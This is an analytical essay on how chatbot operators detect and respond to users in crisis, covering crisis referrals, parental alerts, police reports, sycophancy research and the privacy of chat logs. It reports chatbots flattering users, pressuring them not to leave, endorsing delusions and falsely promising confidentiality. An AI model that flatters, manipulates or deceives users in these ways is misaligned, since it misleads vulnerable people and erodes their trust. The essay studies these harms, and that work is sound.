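In May 2026, OpenAI announced a record of this kind, called a safety summary. It is a short, factual note about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses the note in later conversations only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. If the man with the dog had told ChatGPT in one conversation that he wanted to die, and asked for help with the letters in another, a summary could help ChatGPT connect the two.

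OpenAI keeps these notes separate from ChatGPT's general memory and "only for a limited time", but it does not say how long. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long the model should use it. A short limit could leave ChatGPT without the note if a suicidal crisis returns after several months, while a long one could make it respond too cautiously to a harmless question in June because of a bad week in March.

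The company reported these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The summaries probably contributed little to the 50% figure, because in a single conversation the model can already read what the user wrote earlier. That gain presumably comes from training the model to use the context better. The second row better indicates what summaries add, though OpenAI doesn't separate their effect from that of the training.

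OpenAI also doesn't say whether these are relative gains or gains in percentage points. If the earlier model responded safely 40% of the time, a relative gain of 50% would bring it to 60%, while a gain of 50 points would bring it to 90%. The company doesn't give the starting rate or the number of test conversations. It says only that the tests were internal and used challenging conversations that imitated high-risk situations. The figures are therefore evidence that ChatGPT improved, but we can't tell from them how often it still fails or whether any user was safer as a result.

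In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying than it looks because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations. If the model confuses a novelist with her suicidal narrator, ChatGPT may treat her as a person in crisis for as long as the summary is kept. OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for her to see or correct it. On average, however, the summaries seem to do little harm in ordinary chats, where users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

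From January 2027, New York's limit on reusing a minor's personal and health information could prevent ChatGPT from using some of the summaries when it replies to teenagers.

### Where to set the threshold

Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger a response. By the Raines' count, a threshold of 50% would have sent a reviewer 181 of their son's messages over several months, while a threshold of 90% would have sent 23.

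An operator could also count flagged messages and ignore their exact scores. The Raines describe a rise to more than twenty flagged messages a week, which a rule that triggered at ten a week would have caught.

Lower thresholds catch more people in danger but add to the false alarms, which already outnumber real cases when the danger is rare. Setting a different threshold for each response makes sense. A chatbot can reply more gently on weak evidence, but an operator should be much surer before calling the police.

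### A more careful reply

The least intrusive response is to change what the chatbot writes. ChatGPT may refuse part of a request, try to calm the user or leave out details that someone could misuse.

There is good evidence that developers can improve these replies. In October 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. Automated scoring rated the new version compliant with the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Experts who compared replies found 39% fewer undesired ones from the new version than from GPT-4o. Neither test measured what users did after reading a reply.

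A false alarm usually does little harm here. A crime writer might get a vaguer answer than she wanted, or a student might have to explain why he is asking about a massacre.

### A crisis line

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refers suicidal users to the 988 line in the United States, to Samaritans in the UK and to findahelpline.com elsewhere. Showing a number by mistake does little harm, although people who see it too often may start to ignore it.

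A referral can fail because the chatbot never gives it, the user ignores it or the helpline doesn't help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) found that ChatGPT still failed to give more than one in four of the crisis referrals that its testers thought a teenager's messages warranted.

The second failure is probably common too. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that users can easily ignore these messages. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the newsletter that people might find it easier to press a button than to switch to their phone app.

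Many of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot. The researchers take this as a sign that giving out phone numbers may not work for everyone.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the logs are a weak test of crisis lines. Chatbots often failed to discourage self-harm or refer the user to help, so many replies to suicidal messages didn't include a helpline number. The logs can't reliably show who called, and a call can help someone even if they are in crisis again a month later. The sample also leaves out successes, because someone who called a helpline, felt better and stopped using the chatbot would be unlikely to donate their messages to a study of harm.

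Operators could learn more by counting how many users tap a helpline link. They could also randomly give some users a call button and others a phone number, then compare how many get through to someone.

### A different model

ChatGPT can also pass a sensitive conversation to another model. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that if a user had selected certain models, ChatGPT would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant to give a helpful reply more quickly.

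DelusionEval gives some reason to expect that switching models would help, since GPT-5.4 endorsed far fewer delusions than GPT-4o when it took over the same conversations. But GPT-5.4 did worse when the history was longer, so switching models while keeping the old messages may solve only part of the problem.

Users are more likely to notice a false alarm if it switches them to another model than if it only prompts a more careful reply. Someone attached to one model may feel that their companion's personality has changed mid-conversation, and software changes of that kind have badly upset some Replika users.

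### Ending the conversation

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to automatically end a chat that showed signs of someone fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company may temporarily suspend an account after several such endings. In the announcement, OpenAI did not define the warning signs or say how many chats it had ended, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

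Without such figures, the case for ending chats rests on how chatbots work. The chatbot's earlier replies may keep a delusional spiral going, and a new conversation doesn't contain them. Ending the chat also stops the chatbot from helping with an attack, at least for the moment, but a determined person can switch to another company's chatbot, which has no record of the conversation.

False alarms could hurt people who need to talk. Some people have violent thoughts that horrify them, and a woman with an abusive partner may write about wanting to hurt him. If the chat then closes, they may conclude they shouldn't tell anyone.

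This danger is greater for suicidal users, but OpenAI's announcement covers only violence. When Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

Since September 2025, parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's have been able to receive an alert about possible acute distress. They can't read the conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI offered adults something similar. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

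1. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation.
3. Trained reviewers look at the case, which OpenAI tries to do within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way. It includes advice on how to talk about it but nothing from the chat.

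OpenAI's main argument for the feature is that social connection protects people against suicide. That makes it promising, but a person with close friends can still react badly when a company contacts one of them. The warning in the second step lets the user talk to the contact first. It also lets someone who wants to hide their thoughts remove the contact or stop writing about suicide.

An adult must also have chosen a contact before the crisis. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother knew she was struggling and might have learned from an alert how serious it was. But a person who hides suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her may not want to choose one of them as a contact.

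OpenAI acknowledges that alerts may not always reflect what someone is experiencing. A mistaken alert can frighten a friend and embarrass the user, who may confide less afterwards. Even a correct alert could make home more dangerous for a teenager with a violent parent.

#### A test of the parental alerts

Parental alerts are part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched in August 2026. The protections also include a prompt to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

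Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

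The Institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, OpenAI's system waits for a pattern even when a single message is clear enough to justify an alert. A system that checks each message separately has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a pattern. Reviewers may instead have recognised some of the messages as tests, since they came from new accounts with little else in them.

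Common Sense Media helped develop New York's second chatbot law, so it has an interest in the result, but others can easily check the finding. The testers also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A teenager who lies about their age at registration may never get these protections.

### Human review

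Reviewers can recognise a joke, a song lyric or a character in a story that a classifier has mistaken for a real threat. The main difficulty is the number of alerts. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If a classifier flagged 1.13% of them, as in the earlier example, it would produce about 11 million alerts a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take nearly 24,000 full-time reviewers.

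Software therefore has to discard most of the weaker alerts before anyone reads them. The remaining alerts may still be too many for people to review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. One member felt as though her job was reading people's diaries, an intrusion that also affects users whom the software flagged by mistake.

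Reviewers may also be too slow. One participant in the chat log study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Even if OpenAI meets its one-hour target, an alert could come too late for someone in that position, so the chatbot's replies still matter while a case awaits review.

### Reports to the police

OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. The user does not have to mention a target, a method and a time, because someone planning violence may not discuss all three with a chatbot.

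OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every five million weekly users. That rate suggests a high threshold for referral. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without knowing how many users were planning violence, nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold is too high.

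There is little public evidence of benefit either. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference, but did not say what happened after the other referrals.

OpenAI is under pressure to report more people. NBC Palm Springs reports that families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia have sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in their children's deaths and injuries. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* refers to lawsuits over OpenAI's failure to report a school shooter, and criticises the company for disclosing so little about how its system works.

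If operators expect to be sued over an attack they failed to report, but not over a mistaken report, they will tend to report too much. The user bears the consequences of a mistaken report. Police may arrive at the home of someone who was writing a thriller, or of someone with paranoid delusions who already believes the authorities are watching him.

The procedure for suicidal users is different. OpenAI's April 2026 account mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. For a suicidal adult with no trusted contact, the steps it describes end with ChatGPT urging the person to seek help. China's rules go further by requiring operators to contact an adult's emergency contact if there is a clear threat to life.

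OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The most useful figures would be the number of alerts at each stage, the share that reviewers confirmed, and what the police found after a referral.

### Should crisis responders join the chat?

Moore and colleagues suggest a middle option between showing someone a phone number and contacting other people about them. Crisis responders could review flagged chats and step in directly, in the same window, so the user wouldn't have to make a call or explain everything again. Heidecke told Platformer that OpenAI was exploring ways to connect people with mental health experts, though he didn't describe this exact arrangement.

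Moore and colleagues suggest exploring the idea but acknowledge that it is hard to flag chats without many false positives. They recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check. If seven in eight alarms were false, responders would spend most of their time with people who weren't in crisis while others waited.

Some users would also object to a stranger joining the conversation. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so they might feel betrayed and move to an app that nobody monitors. Delusional users could react worse. Several participants in the chat log study feared that someone would erase their "conscious" chatbot, and a responder who interrupted it might seem to confirm that fear. The operator would also have to make it unmistakable that the new messages came from a human, the reverse of the usual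 disclosure that a chatbot is an AI.

Most of these objections are weaker if ChatGPT offers to bring a trained person into the conversation and does so only if the user accepts. A novelist would decline, which would spare the responders many false alarms, but some people in real danger would decline too. An operator could measure this by randomly showing users either the offer or the usual helpline message and comparing how many in each group went on to talk to a human.

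## Does changing the chatbot's behaviour work better than warning its users?

A label or reminder leaves the chatbot's replies unchanged and relies on the user to discount them. Developers can instead change the replies by training the chatbot to flatter less, stop claiming to have feelings, avoid declarations of love and let people go when they say goodbye. They can also switch off its memory or stop offering open-ended chat to children.

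There is good evidence that changing the chatbot works better against flattery than warning the user. The evidence on the other measures is weaker, because researchers have tested several changes at once, used simulated people or run no trial.

### Less sycophancy

Constant agreement can make people more confident when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models' replies described the writer as not at fault in 51% of cases.

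In a further experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version and others to a version that the researchers had modified not to be sycophantic. The first group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

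The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues can be roughly compared with the one by Cheng and colleagues, because it used the same kinds of conflict, measured the same two outcomes and built its sycophantic chatbot in the same way. Cheng and colleagues give their results in points, but their margins of error imply that one standard deviation was about 1.6 points for the first outcome and 1.9 for the second. The table uses these figures to convert their results to standard deviations.

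| Change | Belief in being in the right | Intention to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sycophantic chatbot instead of a sycophantic one | about −0.6 | about +0.3 |
| Sycophantic chatbot with an AI label | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophantic chatbot with a sycophancy warning | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Sycophantic chatbot with a warning that mentions harms | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Changing the chatbot's behaviour reduced people's certainty by about three times the largest reduction that either warning could plausibly have produced. It is less certain that changing the chatbot also worked better for repairing the conflict, because the margins of error overlap.

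The comparison is imperfect because these were separate experiments with different participants. The non-sycophantic chatbot may also have actively challenged people, which could have affected them more than removing the flattery alone. Both experiments measured people's stated intentions straight after a short chat.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026) avoided the problem of active challenge by including a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day or had no assigned chatbot. Afterwards, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), but spent no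 less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that human company became less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as other people did.

However, when another 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If only one company reduces flattery, it may therefore lose customers to the others, which is an argument for applying the same rule to all companies.

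Training a chatbot to be accurate is not a full substitute for making it less sycophantic. In the mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that invented claims to please the user caused more delusional spirals than one that invented them just as often but at random, because random errors don't consistently reinforce the belief the user already leans toward.

### Less warmth and fewer claims of feeling

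A chatbot that writes about its feelings can lead users to believe it has them. Freire and colleagues list self-reference and emotional expression among the language features that give people the impression of a mind. If those features create that impression even in people who know they are talking to a machine, removing them should work better than adding a notice.

The best test with real people is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to adjust how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Its behaviour ranged from being cold and formal to joking, simulating emotions,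 claiming to have had experiences of its own and signalling that it was invested in the user.

The table shows how people assigned the relationship-seeking versions differed from those assigned the formal ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
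| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

The warmer versions improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but after a month the two groups did not differ detectably in emotional or social health. The increase in belief in AI consciousness matters particularly here because the usual notice does not contradict that belief.

Attachment peaked when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking, and the most effusive version put some people off. Toning down an extremely affectionate companion might therefore make users more attached to it. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's default behaviour to the level that produced the most attachment.

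The experiment can't show which change matters most, because the steering vector altered humour, claims of emotion and personal disclosures together. A chatbot that stayed friendly but never claimed to be sentient or in love might produce nearly as much attachment, or much less.

#### A field experiment on persona

Companies have a commercial reason to prefer warm chatbots. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot platform Agnes AI randomly assigned 9,586 new users to a chatbot with either a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. Both versions had the same underlying model and capabilities. The warm persona increased the number of sessions by 8.1%, their total duration by 10.6% and the number of exchanges by 24.2%.

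These users averaged fewer than two sessions each, so the increase comes to about two extra exchanges per person. But the effect was far larger for people whose first message was social, such as those looking for company or role-play. After their first session, they came back for 49.4% more sessions with the warm persona than similar users did with the neutral one.

The experiment shows that persona affects how much people use a chatbot. It doesn't show harm, since Li and colleagues didn't measure loneliness or dependence, and some of the extra use was productive, as people given the warm persona had the chatbot make 12.3% more files, such as images and reports.

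### Letting people leave

A chatbot that pressures users to stay works against any break prompt. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard found such pressure in companion apps and tested its effect in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After people said goodbye, manipulative replies increased their engagement by up to 14 times. The increase came from curiosity and anger, not enjoyment.

The multiple is probably large because few people keep chatting for long after an ordinary goodbye. The experiments also measured only the minutes at the end of one chat, so they don't show that the tactic leads to dependence. Still, removing the tactic is one of the easiest changes to justify, because users lose very little without it.

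Some of the pressure on users comes from their own sense of obligation to the chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who knew that his companion was a program but stopped talking to her for a day, troubled by what would happen to her if he could no longer visit. Other users describe guilt about deleting or neglecting a companion, and some companions make this worse by writing that they are hurt or afraid. A chatbot that never claimed to suffer in the user's absence would at least not add to that guilt.

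### Switching off memory

The first version of ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words of a conversation, according to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026). Some models can now take in more than a million tokens (short pieces of text), and several also carry personal details from one conversation to the next. This raises the worry that a delusion or an attachment formed in one chat will shape all the later ones. DelusionEval supports this indirectly, as it found that GPT-5.4 gave worse replies when it was given more of a troubled conversation.

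Among ordinary users, a chatbot's memory seems to matter less than its warmth. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied whether the chatbot could see a participant's earlier chats. People clearly noticed the difference, but memory didn't affect how much they liked the chatbot or their health after a month. It made them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend (3.0 points) and AI as more conscious (4.5 points). In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot even though it started afresh each time.

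Neither study tested memory on people with delusions, for whom the case for limiting it is strongest.

### Intervening in delusional conversations

The three main tests of remedies for delusional conversations used language models to play the users.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, a system that simulates users with conditions such as psychosis, mania or depression. It ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and another model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was. The researchers then replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one, and compared how the conversation continued from the safer reply and from the original.

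When a safer version replaced a bad reply, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning, and a difference remained for five turns without clearly fading. This fits the finding that a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, and suggests that catching the first bad reply has a lasting benefit. But the average improvement was only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The scoring model's input also included the earlier messages, so the safer reply may have influenced the scores for later ones.

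Shimgekar and colleagues gave the chatbot the simulated user's current score for delusional language, a remedy that avoids the cost of retraining. With GPT-5, the scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.02 per turn without this information and fell by about the same amount with it. The two smaller models showed the same reversal. Chatbots given the score stopped elaborating on the user's premises and instead asked neutral questions or offered support without agreeing. A falling score could mean that the simulated user had begun to doubt the delusion, or only that the conversation had changed subject.

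#### Recognising distress is not enough

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of instruction, most of which did not stop chatbots from endorsing delusions. The study simulated 30 people who became steadily more distressed over 16 turns and eventually mentioned harming themselves or others. It simulated each person both with and without a delusion to isolate the delusion's effect.

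Several models handled distress much better when the user had no delusion. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, urged the user to seek help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. It had detected the distress in both cases. When the researchers asked models to rate the distress, the ratings were similar with and without the delusion. The models seem to have followed the logic of the delusion instead, for example by treating self-harm as spiritually meaningful.

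The researchers tried seven remedies on the four open models that had done badly. Asking the model to assess the user's distress before replying cut the odds of a harmful reply by 64% when there was no delusion, but helped very little when there was one. A standing instruction to be safe made models recommend help more often but didn't significantly reduce their endorsement of delusions. Having the model summarise the conversation first made it less likely to recommend help, possibly because the summary repeated the delusional material.

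The only remedy that significantly reduced the endorsement of delusions had the model assess whether the user held delusional beliefs and then write itself advice on how to respond. This remedy depended on the assessment being accurate, and some models did it badly. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, while a small Llama model wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were distressed but not delusional.

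The choice of model made more difference than any of these instructions. Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% to 61% for the open models. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that training data partly explains the difference. If so, small operators that build companions on open models may not be able to prevent this with a better prompt.

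### No open-ended chat for minors

A company can remove a feature instead of trying to make every reply safe. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use its characters to make things such as stories and videos.

No published study appears to show whether teenagers are better off as a result of Character.AI's changes. Some may have spent more time with friends, and others may have moved to another app or lied about their age. The company can see how many users stopped using their accounts or claimed to be adults, but it can't see what happened to them afterwards.

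Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. The posts describe AI companions as a source of comfort and a place to explore identity or rehearse relationships, but also describe emotional dependence, damage to schoolwork and companions replacing other people. Knowing that the AI was artificial didn't prevent guilt, grief or distress, which is a reason to doubt that labels protect users, and also a reason to end such relationships carefully.

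### What users may lose

Banning chatbots from ever claiming to be human or to have feelings would most obviously harm fiction, because they couldn't play convincing characters. This is the objection to a literal reading of New York's S9051B. Developers could allow such claims inside a story that the user has clearly set up, and require the chatbot to step out of character when the user sincerely asks what it is. This rule would have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, who repeatedly asked whether the chatbot "Big sis Billie" was real. It would work less well for someone who can no longer tell the story from real life, and a model may misjudge which questions are sincere.

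Some limits would suit people who enjoy role-play. The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected include complaints about characters drifting into romance or sex that the user didn't want.

A change that makes a chatbot safer can also feel like a loss to its users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a more capable model, people who missed its familiar personality protested, which led OpenAI to restore it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The coldest version didn't prevent this. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to it at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

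Operators can at least give notice and avoid changing a persona during a crisis. Knox and colleagues suggest giving the companion a happy ending, as with some Tamagotchi virtual pets, which grew up, found a partner and left. This might comfort some users, but it also encourages the belief that the companion has a life to go on to.

#### Warmth without agreement

A more cautious chatbot may be colder to someone in distress, but it doesn't seem to have to be. Aquilina and colleagues simulated delusional conversations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally unlikely to endorse a delusion. On a scale from 0 to 2, where higher scores mean more dismissive of the user's emotions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. The size of that gap is uncertain because human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive.

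Psychiatrists are taught to acknowledge what a patient feels without agreeing with the delusion. A chatbot can write that it must be terrifying to feel watched without confirming that anyone is watching. The simulations partly support this distinction. When a model accepted a delusional premise for several turns in a row, it became less likely to recommend help. When the user was in ordinary distress, accepting their account was associated with recommending help slightly more often.

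Flattery is harder to identify in everyday conflicts, where no fact settles who is right. Telling a woman that her anger at her sister makes sense could be kindness, flattery or an accurate judgement, and the chatbot has heard only her side. A vague legal ban on flattery may make it safest for developers to build chatbots that comfort nobody. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, before offering any validation, models could ask questions that help people reason through the situation. That seems a better target than a neutral tone, because developers can check whether a model asked about the other person's side.

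### Labels and behaviour together

Labels work better when they tell people something they don't know. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect, a larger reduction than many design changes could be expected to achieve. But this depended on people taking in the message, and only 79.1% of those who saw the disclosure correctly recalled it afterwards. Changing the chatbot's replies also reaches people who skip the notice.

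A label has the advantage that a fixed banner reads the same after 400 messages, while a chatbot's trained behaviour may weaken over a long conversation. Testing one reply or one short chat is therefore not enough to show that a change in behaviour works.

Hardly any studies test both approaches together. Chandra and colleagues did so only in their mathematical model. Researchers could extend the conflict experiments by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, each with or without a warning. This would show whether a warning still helps when the chatbot is neutral, or makes people distrust its sound advice.

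## Who may read the conversations, and who checks the companies?

Monitoring requires software or a person to read what users write, but many people confide in a chatbot because they think nobody else will see it. Checking the operators raises the same problem, because an outsider can't judge how well a chatbot responds to suicidal users without seeing some of their conversations.

### What operators keep

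An operator usually keeps much more than the messages. Its records can include uploaded files, account details, IP addresses, notes the chatbot saved to its memory and the results of monitoring.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI's parent company has revealed in unusual detail what such records contain. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), citing California's attorney general, reports that the company put up for sale the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat is linked to a user's profile. The data also include risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged, so a buyer could acquire monitoring records along with the chats.

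Some users had good reason to expect their conversations to stay private. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, describes a Justice Department filing that quotes a Character.AI chatbot calling itself "a safe, confidential space" and promising to share nothing without permission. According to the filing, the company's privacy policy was "ambiguous" and suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recounts that when two consumer groups tested a chatbot posing as a therapist, it promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me".

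An AI-identity disclosure doesn't correct that belief. A notice about who may read the conversation might do more good, because most users don't already know who can.

#### The sale of the chats

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data, but the draft sale contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 17 November, the judge ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect users.

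The lead bidder for the chats, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was only days old. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the company's offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again. Hong (2026) adds in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

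Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The chief executive said the new owner was committed to maintaining the platform's safety standards. Forty-two attorneys general have objected to the sale. A court hearing is due in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

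Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in 2025, but Brinsa points out that this did nothing about their earlier chats. The states say the platform lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. If so, many children's conversations are probably filed under adult accounts, where a rule protecting minors' data would not cover them.

#### Other readers

Operators' reviewers read flagged conversations, and police can obtain others with a warrant. American courts generally protect what a patient tells a psychotherapist, but no equivalent privilege covers what a user tells a chatbot. Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. For several months in 2025, the court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI made the company keep chats that users had deleted.

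### Why removing names is not enough

Researchers who want to share conversations usually try to de-identify them, which means removing whatever could show who wrote them. For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues used software to replace names and other identifiers with invented ones, and then eight members of the team read the excerpts and removed what the software had missed. They released the short excerpts under a data use agreement but withheld the versions with hundreds of earlier messages, because they could not reliably de-identify conversations of that length.

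Part of the difficulty is the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose the two steps together overlook an identifying detail in one message out of every 1,000. The chance that at least one such detail remains is then:

- 2% in an excerpt of 20 messages;
- 33% in a conversation of 400 messages;
- over 99% in one of 5,067 messages, the longest in the study of 19 users.

Details that are harmless alone can also identify someone when combined. In a city with 500,000 adults, perhaps 5,000 are nurses. If one nurse in 50 has twins, that leaves 100 people, and if one in 100 of them moved from Portugal last year, that leaves one. She may have mentioned these facts weeks apart, and software that looks for names or addresses would remove none of them. Removing every such fact would protect her, but a researcher would lose much of what they need to understand the conversation.

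De-identification can also distort a test. DelusionEval's software sometimes replaced a name with a full name and a professional title, which looks odd in a casual chat and may have signalled to the models that they were being tested.

Withholding the long transcripts was the right decision, but it means other researchers can't obtain the data behind the finding that GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often after a long history. They can rerun the analysis of short excerpts, but they need long conversations of their own to check the effect of length.

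### Objections to monitoring

People may stop confiding in a chatbot if they know someone could read their messages. Suppose 1,000 people at risk of suicide would write openly to an unmonitored chatbot, and a classifier detects 90% of those who do. If monitoring makes 300 of them keep quiet, the classifier finds 630 people instead of 900. Those 300 also lose whatever help the chatbot would have given them. The operator sees fewer alerts and may conclude that its users are doing better.

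It is hard to say how many people would stop mentioning suicide if they knew a person might read their conversations. An operator could find out by showing a prominent notice about human review to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing how often they and other users mention suicide. Some of those who stop might move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no operator can monitor their conversations.

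The possibility of a call to the police strengthens this effect, especially for people frightened by their own violent thoughts. A high threshold for referrals helps only if users know about it.

Parental alerts depend on the parent being helpful, which may not be true for a teenager with a violent parent or a gay teenager whose family would not accept them. OpenAI's alerts leave out the conversation, but a parent who receives one can demand to see the phone. California's choice between notifying a parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line looks better given this risk, though it means some supportive parents will not hear about a crisis. A child could also name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

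Age checks affect adults too, since an operator can't identify the children without checking everyone. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, counts age verification among the ineffective ideas that lawmakers have carried over from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But parental controls protect only children whose parents use them. The privacy objection to age checks is strongest when an operator keeps proof of identity with intimate conversations, because a leak or a sale would expose both. It is much weaker when the check confirms only an age group, or when the operator has to delete the proof afterward, as New York's new law requires.

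### Ways to read and keep less

#### Checks on the user's device

A small classifier could run on the user's phone and show a helpline button without reporting the result to anyone. Apple already checks images for nudity on children's devices in this way. With such a classifier, the conversation would not have to go to a reviewer, but the operator's servers would still receive the messages to generate the replies. Full privacy would require the chatbot itself to run on the phone.

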